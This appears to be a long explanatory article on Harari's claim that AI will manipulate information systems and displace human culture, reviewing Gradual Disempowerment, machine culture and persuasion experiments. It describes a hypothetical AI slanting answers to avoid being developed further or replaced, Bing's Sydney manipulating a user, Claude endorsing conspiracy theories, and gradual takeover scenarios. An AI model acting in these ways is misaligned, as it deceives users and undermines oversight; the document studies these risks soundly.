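# The claim that AI will manipulate society's information systems and displace human culture

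## What the claim says and who makes it

Since 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and author of the bestseller *Sapiens*, has argued that artificial intelligence endangers human societies mainly through language. In his view, programs that write, speak and draw well enough can manipulate a society's information systems, such as the press, courts, search engines and schools, through which it produces, checks, stores and passes on information. Over a longer period they can also displace human culture, so that people make, choose and pass on a shrinking share of their own beliefs, practices, values, art and media. Neither outcome requires robots or violence. His claim is mainly a historical one about what holds large societies together, with an added premise about what the technology can do.

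A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can continue or answer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Training data are the material a program learns from, which for a language model is mostly web pages, books and other human writing. A recommendation system chooses which posts, videos or songs a user sees next, usually by predicting what that user will click on or keep watching. It need not write anything. An AI agent is a language model set up to take actions over many steps, such as posting, buying or running software. Harari uses "agent" more loosely, for any machine that makes decisions by itself, so a remark of his about agents may be about a recommendation system.

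### The essay of April 2023

The best-known version of the argument is *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, which The Economist published in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The Israeli news site Ynet published the full text as *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. In March 2023, Harari had made much the same case in The New York Times with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against manipulative product design.

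Harari argues that institutions depend on stories. Human rights and gods exist because people told stories and wrote laws and scriptures, not because rights are written in our DNA or gods are physical objects. Money depends on stories too. Banknotes are coloured paper, more than 90% of money is only digital information, and its value depends on what bankers, finance ministers and cryptocurrency promoters get others to believe. These stories consist of language, which here includes images and sounds. AI has learned to generate and manipulate language, and may come to do it better than the average person. Harari concludes that something that is not human can change institutions without force, by working directly on the language they consist of.

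Harari also argues that AI differs from older media because it can produce new ideas, whereas the printing press and the radio spread ideas that people had thought of. This difference makes his argument more than an ordinary worry about cheaper propaganda.

Harari explained why stories matter so much in a later interview with the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Edwards (2024), *Humankind's Comparative Advantage*. Chimpanzees cooperate only in small groups, he said, while humans cooperate by the million with people they have never met. Shared stories create the trust between strangers that this requires. For example, a buyer can exchange a worthless piece of paper for bread because both buyer and seller believe the paper has value.

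The premises about institutions are fairly conventional. The philosopher John Searle argued in the 1990s that money is money only because people collectively accept it as money. A currency also depends on tax offices, courts and police, but those too run on written rules. The argument is weakest where it moves from producing language to reshaping institutions. There have always been many capable human storytellers, and most of their stories change nothing. Harari's own examples of storytelling power are Sam Bankman-Fried, Elizabeth Holmes and Bernie Madoff, who persuaded investors for years and did great damage. But reporters, panicked withdrawals and prosecutors eventually brought the frauds to an end, and all three have criminal convictions. For the conclusion to follow, machine-made stories have to reach people, be believed over competing versions and hold up when checked, and the essay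 offers almost no evidence on any of these points.

By saying "hacked", Harari describes an ability as though it were already control. In computing, to hack a system is to get into it without permission, typically through a flaw, and then control it. In Harari's example, AI acquired an ability without breaking into anything. AI programs do also break into computers in the literal sense, but that is a separate subject. The operating system comparison has a similar problem, because an operating system executes the commands it receives, whereas people who read a story may doubt it, laugh at it or scroll past. The phrase works as a metaphor for how central language is, but it should not count as a finding.

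Harari made at least six predictions in the essay, and they vary a good deal in boldness:

- Political content from machines. AI tools would mass-produce political messages and fake news stories. Harari asked readers to imagine the effect on the American presidential race of 2024, the only date attached to any of the six.
- Machine-written scripture. The QAnon movement grew up around anonymous online messages that its followers read as sacred text. As far as Harari knew, people had written all of those messages and bots had only helped to spread them. Future cults might revere texts that no human wrote.
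- Bots that pass as people. Someone might argue at length about abortion or the war in Ukraine with what seems to be a person. The exchange is lopsided: nobody gains by changing a bot's declared opinion, while the bot can refine its messages until they work.
- Artificial intimacy. AI could form close relationships with millions of people, and others could then use the attachment to sell products or candidates.
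- A single adviser. People may come to put every question to one "all-knowing oracle", which would leave search engines, newspapers and advertisements with little purpose.
- A culture that outgrows its models. AI would first imitate the human works it learned from and later depart from them, until people live "inside the dreams of an alien intelligence".

Any of these predictions could come true while the others fail. Some can be checked by counting machine accounts or asking people where they get their news. The last is much harder to test, because Harari's only timeframe is "the coming decades" and he gives no way to tell a new culture from a skilful remix of the old one.

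Harari does offer a case to support his claim about intimacy. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and he lost his job over it. Harari thought Lemoine was probably wrong, and was more interested in his willingness to risk a well-paid job than in the claim itself. The anecdote is striking, but it concerns one man whose job was to talk to the system, and it doesn't show how common such attachment might be or whether anyone could steer it.

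Harari draws a political conclusion from the premise about language. He argues that democracy is a conversation, so a technology that ruins people's ability to converse ruins democracy, and that autocrats gain from the confusion. He called for safety testing before release, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medicines, and for a rule that AI must disclose that it is AI.

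### From stories to systems that nobody understands

In his book *Nexus* (2024), Harari rebuilt the argument around information networks. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine about the book, he began by attacking what he calls the naïve view of information, that more information brings more truth. He argued that truth is hard to establish, complicated and often unpleasant, while fiction can be easy to produce, simple and flattering. Writing a truthful history of Rome, for example, takes years of Latin and archaeology, but someone could invent one in an afternoon. Fiction therefore prevails when information flows freely, unless institutions such as universities, newspapers and courts do the laborious work of checking.

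This repairs part of the 2023 essay. On this account, a large amount of machine-made text might do harm even if no piece of it persuades anyone, because the checkers fall behind. The outcome then depends on the state of the institutions as well as on what AI can do.

Harari also described democracy and dictatorship as two ways of routing information. In a dictatorship, all information goes to one centre, which makes the decisions. In a democracy, many bodies make their own decisions, and elections, courts and free media can correct the centre's mistakes. Soviet planners failed partly because no group of people could process so much information in one place. AI might be able to, and Harari reported the hypothesis that this would favour dictators. He gave two reasons to doubt it. AI also makes mistakes, and a centralised system has no way to correct them. A powerful AI would also be a subordinate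 the autocrat could not control, which is what autocrats have always feared most.

The larger change is in the source of the danger. Harari told Noema that a robot rebellion was nowhere in sight and that the AIs of the day were "idiots" outside a narrow field. They could still gain power because people were inserting them into existing systems. A top corporate tax lawyer would be helpless on the savannah but is very powerful inside the American legal system, because that system responds to lawyers' skills. AI in a bank or a media company would be powerful in the same way. Harari's phrase for this was "the AI bureaucrats, not the Terminators". There would also be no way to switch such AI off, since nobody can shut down all the world's hospitals, schools and armies at once.

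Later in 2024, Harari told Edwards that AIs might invent financial devices that no human could understand, let alone regulate. By 2026 this idea was central to the argument. Harari discussed the wider subject at Davos that year, in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), and in August he gave a long interview to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. According to InoSMI's *ИИ нас победит* (2026), a Russian translation of part of the interview, Harari expects people to hand financial decisions to AI because the mathematics of bond markets is hard for human brains but not for computers. In his scenario, the AIs then build even more complicated instruments, until one day the market collapses, the AI tells a government to do something, and nobody in the room can explain why.

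Harari often compares humans to cattle. He says that when a cow dies depends on bond prices and bankruptcies, though the cow does not know that finance exists. "In 10 years, we could be the cows," he said on a podcast, as reported in Plant Based News' *Artificial Intelligence*. He added that this could happen even if the AIs are not evil and do not try to destroy anyone. In another 2026 interview, covered in Business Today's *Sapiens author warns*, Harari used the term "collective dementia". He argues that humans evolved in forests and find offices unnatural, whereas AIs are "bureaucratic natives".

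Harari discussed the same claim with Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division. Microsoft's own magazine, The Humanist Review, published the conversation on 18 November as *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026). According to a Romanian account, *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni fără a ucide o singură persoană* (2026), Harari fears that within five, ten or twenty years AI will develop financial, governmental and scientific systems beyond humanity's collective understanding, while cities and businesses carry on as normal. Suleyman was more hopeful, citing people's record of adapting and likely gains in medicine, materials and the production of resources. Harari accepted that these gains were possible but asked who would control the abundance and decide how to share it.

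The claim now covers two arguments. In the 2023 version, AI has to persuade people. In the later version it hardly needs to, because people hand over decisions to a system that performs better than they do, and eventually nobody can follow it. Opinion surveys and persuasion experiments help test the first argument but provide little evidence about the second. Testing the second would require finding out who actually makes a bank's decisions and whether anyone there can explain them. Harari himself told The Economist that very few people understand the financial system today and life goes on, so the later argument has to explain why it would be more dangerous if nobody did.

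Trust connects the two arguments. In the August interview, as InoSMI renders it, Harari said that trust is already moving from people to AI. His examples are people who distrust bankers but trust the algorithms behind cryptocurrency, and people who distrust editors but get their news from the algorithm that fills their feed. Neither example supports this well. In *How to safeguard your mind in the age of junk information*, Harari insisted that an automatic machine counts as AI only if it can learn and change by itself, but the basic rules of Bitcoin are code that people wrote and amend. Using a feed is also weak evidence of trusting it.

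Harari still raises the older themes. In the August interview, he again said that AI makes it possible to mass-produce intimacy, according to Antena 3's *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial*. On a London stage in October, he said that AI will take over "everything made of words", including religions of the book, according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026).

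Harari told The Economist that AIs will take control within ten years if development keeps accelerating, but immediately added that this is not inevitable. People still had control in 2026, and he called talk of inevitability irresponsible, criticizing Elon Musk in particular. In London he said that he opposes the race to superintelligence but does not advocate stopping AI, which can do much good in medicine and transport. Asked there how much time was left to act, he replied that nobody has any idea, which fits poorly with the ten-year forecast he gave in August. His conditional forecast is also hard to refute, because if the takeover never comes, he can credit the people who heeded his warning.

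### Related warnings

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made a narrower argument in *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, published in The Atlantic in May 2023. He compared programs that pass for human beings to forged banknotes, which harm more than the people who accept them because everyone then has to doubt genuine notes too. He wanted the law to punish both those who make counterfeit people and those who pass them on, and he hoped for a technical mark like the pattern on banknotes that stops photocopiers from copying them. Dennett objected to deception about who is speaking, so his argument does not cover a chatbot that openly presents itself as a machine, even though such a chatbot could still become the oracle Harari describes or a person's closest friend.

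The "dead internet" idea circulated on fringe forums and got its usual form from a long anonymous post in 2021. The post claimed that bots and automatically generated material had replaced most human activity online by about 2016 or 2017, and that governments and companies had arranged this to control the public. Many people now use the phrase to describe feeds that fill up with machine-made posts, without alleging a conspiracy. The dates in the original claim are years before ChatGPT's release. The idea also concerns the amount of machine-made content, whereas Harari's claim concerns its influence on people, and bots that mostly answer other bots may influence hardly anyone. The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is closest to Harari's later view. It describes how people could lose their hold on the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover.

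### Three kinds of influence

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating three kinds of influence, which differ in where the aim came from. In human-directed influence, a person or organisation uses AI to change what others think, as when a campaign office has a chatbot write a different leaflet for every street. Undirected influence results from training, markets or habit, and nobody intends it. For example, thousands of office workers let the same assistant polish their emails, and after a year the emails sound alike. AI-directed influence serves an aim that no one gave the system. Suppose a customer asks an assistant whether to switch to a competitor, and the assistant slants its answer to stay in use, although neither its maker nor its owner wanted that. Antena 3 reports that Harari gave The Economist a similar hypothetical, in which a user asks an AI whether developing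 it further would be dangerous, and an AI that aims to survive has a reason to say no.

The wording can be identical in all three cases. The same slanted answer would be human-directed if the company had trained the assistant to retain customers, and undirected if the company had only rewarded long conversations and the slant was a by-product.

Harari's main real-world evidence is the behaviour of social media recommendation systems. He told Noema that companies instructed these systems to increase the time people spend on social media, and the systems learned that hate, fear and greed hold attention best. No executive had ordered them to use those emotions. Harari calls this an early example of what happens when an agent that makes its own decisions is released into the world. But the companies set the goal of more engagement, and only the means surprised them. The example therefore shows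 undirected influence and tells us little about machines with purposes of their own. The size of the effect is also disputed. When Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election, they found no detectable change in polarisation.

People make the same mistake when they interpret experiments. When researchers instruct a language model to change volunteers' minds and it succeeds, the result shows what a campaign could do with the model, but not whether a model would ever try this unasked.

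## How culture could come to depend less on people

Harari predicts that AI will outgrow the human works it learned from, but he does not explain how. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism, and its theory is the most developed one behind the claim. The paper describes people losing control through many small steps, each of which looks sensible to whoever takes it. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen, and most of the influence involved is undirected.

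### Why culture has needed people

The theory borrows from the study of cultural evolution, which Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson helped to found in the 1980s. A recipe, a prayer or a conspiracy theory is a cultural variant, one of several versions competing for people's limited attention and memory. People produce variants, select some and pass them on, often with changes. Nothing in this process favours what is true or good for anyone, just as natural selection favours animals that reproduce, whether or not they are happy.

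Some cultural variants spread because they help the people who adopt them, like a better way to store grain, while others spread by playing on fears or by coercion. Both kinds need human hosts, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this has limited how much harm a variant can do. The Shakers, a Christian sect, are a good example, though not one of theirs. They forbade sex even within marriage, so they had to convert or adopt every new member. They had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century and have since dwindled to a handful. More generally, a community whose customs ruin it tends to lose out to its neighbours, and the customs disappear with it.

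Kulveit and colleagues concede that this limit is loose. Competition between groups eliminates practices that ruin a whole community, but many that ruin individuals survive. Foot-binding crippled Chinese girls for centuries without bringing down the communities that practised it. People also steer culture deliberately, through schools, criticism and decisions about what to publish. Campaigns and bans did more to end foot-binding than the collapse of any villages that practised it.

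### What machines can take over

Kulveit and colleagues think AI is the first technology that could gradually replace human thought in creating culture, judging it and being influenced by it. A printing press can copy a pamphlet, but people have to write it, decide whether it is worth printing and be converted by it. Similarly, a library can preserve the Shakers' doctrine after the last believer dies, but the doctrine won't spread unless someone reads it. A language model could write new hymns, a recommendation system could show them to likely converts, and a chatbot could answer the converts' doubts for years. If AI agents also came to read, rate and repost material for one another, the doctrine could circulate without any human believers.

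In *Machine culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues defined the term as culture that machines mediate or generate. They argued that AI was changing the variation, transmission and selection of culture at the same time. Some programs were producing things no person had thought of, chatbots had begun to teach, and recommendation systems were selecting what people saw.

Their best evidence that machines can produce new ideas comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played its move 37 in the second game. A successor, AlphaGo Zero, started without any human games and played 4.9 million against itself in three days. The quality of professional players' decisions, as scored by a similar program, barely changed between 1950 and 2016 and then rose sharply. Copying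 explains only part of the rise. Players also began to make moves that differed from both earlier human moves and the program's.

*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) still treats that 37th move as the canonical example. But Go is an easy case, because the result of a game can show that a strange move was good. In a 2022 experiment described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural Evolution*, people copied a better but unintuitive solution from an AI, and later participants didn't adopt it. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) reports that machine-discovered strategies can last in human groups if people can learn them and recognise that they work better. In both experiments, people determined which of the machine's solutions were passed on, so culture still depended on them.

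That filter would disappear only if machines were also the audience. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) argues that a population of language-model agents meets the conditions for cultural evolution without people. The agents differ in their models and instructions, they can pass information to one another, and some of their strategies do better than others. The paper studied this with a game about giving to others. A machine-only culture is therefore possible in a laboratory, but it remains unclear whether one would ever matter to anyone outside it.

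### Why people might hand it over

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to accept the change because much of it would be pleasant. An AI companion or tutor can offer something like unlimited patience and affection at any hour, which few people can get from others. Machine-made songs and essays can appeal to people without matching the best human work if they are cheap and suit individual tastes. As more conversation and entertainment runs through AI, people who avoid it would miss out on more. People might need AI to access some parts of culture, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts.

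People would lack what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies", the defensive habits that a society learns from bad experiences. Societies took years to grow wary of spam and online radicalisation, and they have had little time to learn how to deal with charming AI romantic partners.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that every feedback loop in this theory pushes in the same direction. People appear in it as onlookers, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. The Luddites smashed textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on the use of AI. Psychologists also describe reactance, the urge to take back a freedom that feels threatened. Jedlička expects the outcome to differ between the United States, China and the European Union, which have very different institutions.

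Kulveit and colleagues partly answer Jedlička's objection by arguing that the economy, the state and culture affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, which reduces resistance. Jedlička's example of the Luddites is also weak, since he admits that their direct impact was often short-lived. Still, the writers' strike shows that people can notice a threat to cultural work early and bargain over it. The objection is stronger against the idea of a gradual, uninterrupted shift than against the mechanism behind it.

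### Which variants win, and how fast

Once machines select and pass on variants, Kulveit and colleagues expect an advantage for those that AI systems can easily process and reproduce. A formula makes the idea concrete. It is an illustration made up for this purpose and comes from none of the papers. Let m be the share of transmission that machines do, h a variant's success with people, and a its success with machines. Success here means the average number of new copies that each copy leaves in one round of retelling. Then:

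success = (1 − m)h + m·a

Suppose people like a long regional ballad, so h is 1.1, but AI systems tend to garble it or pass it over, so a is 0.9. A rival song scores 1.0 with both. When machines do a fifth of the transmission, the ballad scores 1.06 and gains on its rival. At one half, the two songs tie. At four fifths, the ballad scores 0.94 and loses ground, even though people like it as much as before. If the two songs started equally common, the ballad's share at that level would fall to about 22% after twenty rounds.

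Faster change would leave people less time to respond. If a round takes a month, that decline takes twenty months, and somebody may start a festival to save the ballad before it ends, but with daily rounds it takes only twenty days. Kulveit and colleagues argue that faster cultural evolution would be dangerous even if AI systems favoured exactly what people favour. Companies already test versions of a page on live users and keep the one that holds attention best. A much faster search of this kind could find more addictive entertainment or more compelling conspiracy theories, and people would have less time to learn to resist them.

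Under this formula, the old limit on harm could also fail. A variant so destructive that no person will carry it has an h of zero, so without machines it dies out at once. But if machines do nine tenths of the transmission and its success with them is 1.2, it scores 1.08 and beats the rival song.

The argument depends on a and h diverging. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and recommendation systems learn from what people click, so a variant that people like will often do well with machines too. If the ballad's success with machines were 1.0 or more, it would never lose, however large m became. But clicks are a poor guide to what people value, so some gap is likely. People also have some control over m, because they can stop using a system they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues give no measurements of any of the three quantities, so the theory gives the direction of the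 pressure but not its strength.

### The Sydney example

Kulveit and colleagues give one real example of a variant that suits machines. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations, the chatbot sometimes took on a personality called Sydney, after Microsoft's internal code name. Sydney was moody, defensive about its identity, and at times hostile or manipulative. Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, published a conversation in which it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Other users posted their own exchanges, and many tried to provoke more.

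Microsoft had not designed the Sydney personality. Screenshots, news stories and commentary about it entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies could easily play the character. Kulveit and colleagues cite a pseudonymous experimenter, xlr8harder, who found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B starts behaving like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

The harm was small, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. Roose wrote that he had trouble sleeping afterwards. Microsoft was embarrassed and within days limited the length of conversations. AI companies now usually adjust their public chatbots to keep such a personality from emerging.

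The case is weak evidence for the theory because Sydney was also very successful with people, who did most of the spreading because they found it fascinating. A language model's ability to play Sydney on request doesn't show that the character is spreading among machines, since a model can also play Hamlet on request. The evidence would be stronger if models adopted the character unprompted, and did so more often after training on text about it. The case does show that a pattern can pass from one company's model to the public web and on to another company's model without anyone planning it, and that people can select against a variant with some success.

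### Losing influence and losing everything

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, one of which is relative disempowerment, where human culture flourishes but makes up a shrinking share of all culture. They compare this with the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. Human novelists and musicians might likewise produce more than before for a small niche, or direct AI systems that do most of the work. Some might write mainly for AI readers, as video makers already cater to recommendation algorithms. Kulveit and colleagues do not think this is obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would be less able to correct course if culture changed in harmful ways.

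The example of Indigenous cultures shows that a culture can be lively and still have little influence, but it doesn't show that AI would cause this. Governments took Indigenous land by force and banned ceremonies, and the culture that took over was also human.

In absolute disempowerment, people no longer benefit from culture at all. Culture might change too fast for anyone to follow, or AI networks might use people as a resource in ideological battles that people barely understand. At the extreme, cultural systems would be run mainly by and for AI, and would manage human behaviour instead of expressing anything human. This is a forecast, and nothing observed so far comes close to it.

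### A loss that nobody notices

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, extends the theory by dividing displacement into three kinds. Production displacement occurs when machine-made works draw attention away from human-made ones because they are cheaper and better suited to each person. Selection displacement occurs when algorithms determine which ideas and styles reach people. Participation displacement occurs when AI systems replace the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they believe. Sahoo considers participation displacement the most profound because it cuts the link between culture and human experience. It could occur without the other two, for example if a person read only human-written novels chosen by a human bookseller but discussed them only with a chatbot.

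Sahoo's boldest claim is that cultural loss is hard to notice because of what it changes in people. They notice when they can't find work or when their votes stop counting. But culture shapes what people want, so those whose culture has drifted may feel no loss because they now want different things. Kulveit and colleagues make the related point that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures.

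The claim has some merit, but its strong form is very hard to test. If people would be content whether or not AI had captured their culture, their contentment is no evidence either way. Sahoo's definition of memetic capture makes testing even harder, because it requires that people "can no longer recognise the displacement as such". Sahoo presents Sydney as memetic capture on a micro-scale, but this doesn't seem to fit the definition, because newspapers around the world reported on Sydney. The argument also applies to every earlier cultural change, such as literacy, which changed what people wanted and left few readers who mourn the oral epic. Calling a change a loss requires a standard other than people's present wishes, such as their health, friendships or freedom to leave.

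Evidence could still bear on a weaker version of the claim. Sahoo proposes an index of human influence on culture, which assumes that outsiders can count who makes and selects cultural works without asking whether anyone minds. Such counts could show displacement but not whether it did harm. Researchers could also compare heavy users of AI with similar people who hardly use it, and the differences between countries that Jedlička expects would help with this comparison. Better still, volunteers could write down what they value before they start using an AI companion, use it for a year and then give it up for a few months. If most returned to their earlier values and were glad of it, that would suggest a loss they had not felt at the time. It would be evidence against such a loss if they still endorsed the change after experiencing both ways of life.

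Any such study has to separate the effect of machines from ordinary cultural change. *Technohybridism* (2026) proposes a way to do this for changes in word meanings. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that the baseline is hard to establish because tools have always shaped culture.

There is some evidence about AI's influence on individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for exchanges that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In separate data from users who submitted feedback, the riskier conversations got a thumbs-up more often than the average one, so user approval is a poor way to detect the risk.

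Among the cases where harm seemed to have actually happened, users in one group of about 50 had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most kept believing them. In another group of about 50, users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it immediately. "It wasn't me," some wrote. Users thus tended not to notice when their beliefs were distorted, but they often noticed when their actions felt false.

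Sahoo's argument is mostly about values, and Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases involving values. They caution that they could detect harm only if the user recognised it within the same conversation, so they would miss slow changes. Findings about single conversations are also limited evidence about a whole culture. Two of the researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and Sharma, the lead author, was at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when the paper came out.

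Sahoo's remedy has a related problem. Sahoo proposes that citizens' assemblies set the rules for AI in culture, but the assemblies might freely choose more AI. Sahoo says others must respect such a choice and admits that this leaves a tension with no clean resolution. If AI had already captured the citizens' wishes, it is unclear why their vote should decide the matter. But if their vote deserves respect, people can still judge their own culture, and the loss is not fully hidden.

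### The comparison with print and markets

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in Science, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models give people access to what other people have written, drawn and said, as print and libraries do. They reject the picture of AI as a new participant in culture. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, along with the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025), one of the four co-authors, defines a cultural technology as one that modifies how culture passes from mind to mind, and on this view those minds are still human.

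They also compare large models with markets and bureaucracies, which condense a complicated world into usable summaries. A price summarizes supply and demand, so buyers don't need to know the details. Such summaries leave things out, sometimes disastrously. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market.

Farrell and colleagues do not mean the comparison to be reassuring, since print helped bring about the French Revolution, and they take seriously the risk that large models will make culture more uniform. But they expect the effects to depend on politics and institutions. Editors and libel law tempered the effects of print, and deposit insurance did the same for banking, because people fought for them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi apply this argument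 to the idea that AI will strengthen dictatorships, which they trace to Harari among others. They suggest that if Chinese leaders judge local officials by AI-written reports, the officials will learn to plant flattering material in the sources, so people would still be outwitting one another through the new medium.

Kulveit and colleagues would answer that earlier tools could not replace people at every stage. Markets need customers with money, and print needs writers and readers. This is a strong objection to any argument from history alone, because no past technology made people optional. Farrell and colleagues accept that more agent-like systems are possible in principle, but in March 2025 they judged all existing ones to be very far from human abilities. That judgment quickly became outdated, since AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision.

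The two views are compatible as long as people remain the audience. A language model can be a cultural technology in Farrell's sense and still put songwriters out of work, and the songs that survive will be ones that people want to hear. The views conflict if AI agents become a large share of those who read, choose and pay. Brinkmann and colleagues expect a hybrid culture in which people keep doing some things for their own sake, and they point out that the car did not end people's interest in running. People still run because they enjoy it, but most no longer run to get from place to place.

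## How far AI can change minds in conversation

Persuasion is the part of Harari's claim that researchers have measured best. Tens of thousands of participants have argued with chatbots about immigration, the minimum wage or a conspiracy theory they believe in, while researchers recorded how much their opinions changed. In nearly all of these experiments, humans directed the AI's attempts to influence people. The effects are large by the standards of political campaigning, but it is much less clear how they carry over outside experiments, where nobody pays people to take part.

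### How an experiment measures persuasion

In a typical experiment, each participant rates their agreement with a political statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). Participants are then randomly assigned to talk with a language model that tries to change their minds or, in the control group, one that chats about something unrelated. Everyone then rates the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so if the first group ends at 58 and the control group at 48, the effect is 10 percentage points.

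Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the morning's news affects both equally. People who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever they did in between. To allow for this, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, gave some believers in conspiracy theories a control conversation with the model about cats and dogs, firefighters or American medicine.

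A ten-point effect may mean that everyone warmed to the idea slightly, rather than that one person in ten changed sides. Some researchers instead compare the share of supporters in each group. They also report the result in percentage points, so the two measures are easy to confuse. Others use standard deviations, which measure an effect relative to how widely opinions vary in the group. If opinions follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.36 standard deviations moves someone from the middle of the group to above about 64% of it.

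### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). The researchers had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with adults in the United Kingdom and collected 76,977 responses. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) puts the number of participants at more than 42,000. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

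The best commercial models shifted people's views by about ten points. GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, had a 41% larger effect in conversation than through a 200-word message, which shifted readers' views by 6.1 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be only 1.59 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, were 3.5 points apart. That is more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

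The researchers then tried post-training aimed at persuasion. They built a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would shift a user's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This method is the closest experimental counterpart to Harari's bot that refines its messages until they work. It added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point shift that freely available models achieved without it, but only 0.63 points to the 9.8-point shift of commercial models. Training a model to imitate thousands of successful dialogues made no measurable difference.

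Personalisation mattered surprisingly little. Across several methods, information about the participant, such as age, politics or stated reasons for an opinion, added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. Argyle (2025) likewise found that neither tailored messages nor interaction with an AI did much better than one generic message. The two studies had different results on the value of conversation, but neither supports the fear that a campaign can become much more persuasive by knowing each voter's profile. However, a chatbot responds to what its user types, so even a conversation without a profile is somewhat personalised.

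The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It gained 2.29 points over simply asking the model to be as persuasive as possible, while the next-best strategy gained 1.37. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, according to checks of 466,769 claims they made. A developer who trains a model only for persuasion may therefore unintentionally make it say more false things.

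### Voters before an election

Also in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments in Nature on voters in three countries. According to an AFP report in Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale before the 2024 American election. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to ten points before their 2025 elections. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that roughly one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

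Americans had heard about Trump for years, which may be why their opinions shifted less. Smithsonian Magazine reports shifts of roughly 10 to 14 points in a smaller American experiment about legalising psychedelic drugs, a question on which fewer people have fixed views.

Changing a stated intention is easier than changing a vote. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* pointed out that the participants had volunteered and knew they were in an experiment with a chatbot, and that the experiment did not measure how they actually voted. They also heard from only one side, whereas in a real campaign both sides could use chatbots and some of the effects would cancel out.

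Models may also be better at creating doubt than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether a model could strengthen or weaken participants' existing views on housing, immigration or economic policy. The model reduced their confidence in those views for up to 21 days but had no detectable strengthening effect. A campaign could therefore use this to discourage its opponent's supporters but not to motivate its own.

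### Against human experts

A ten-point shift would matter less if any competent person could produce it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic's Claude with videos of people arguing for a policy, including real campaign advertisements, and found no consistent advantage for the chatbot. About a year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models were more persuasive than the videos. Support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition rose by 20.3 percentage points with the models and 13.5 with the human video.

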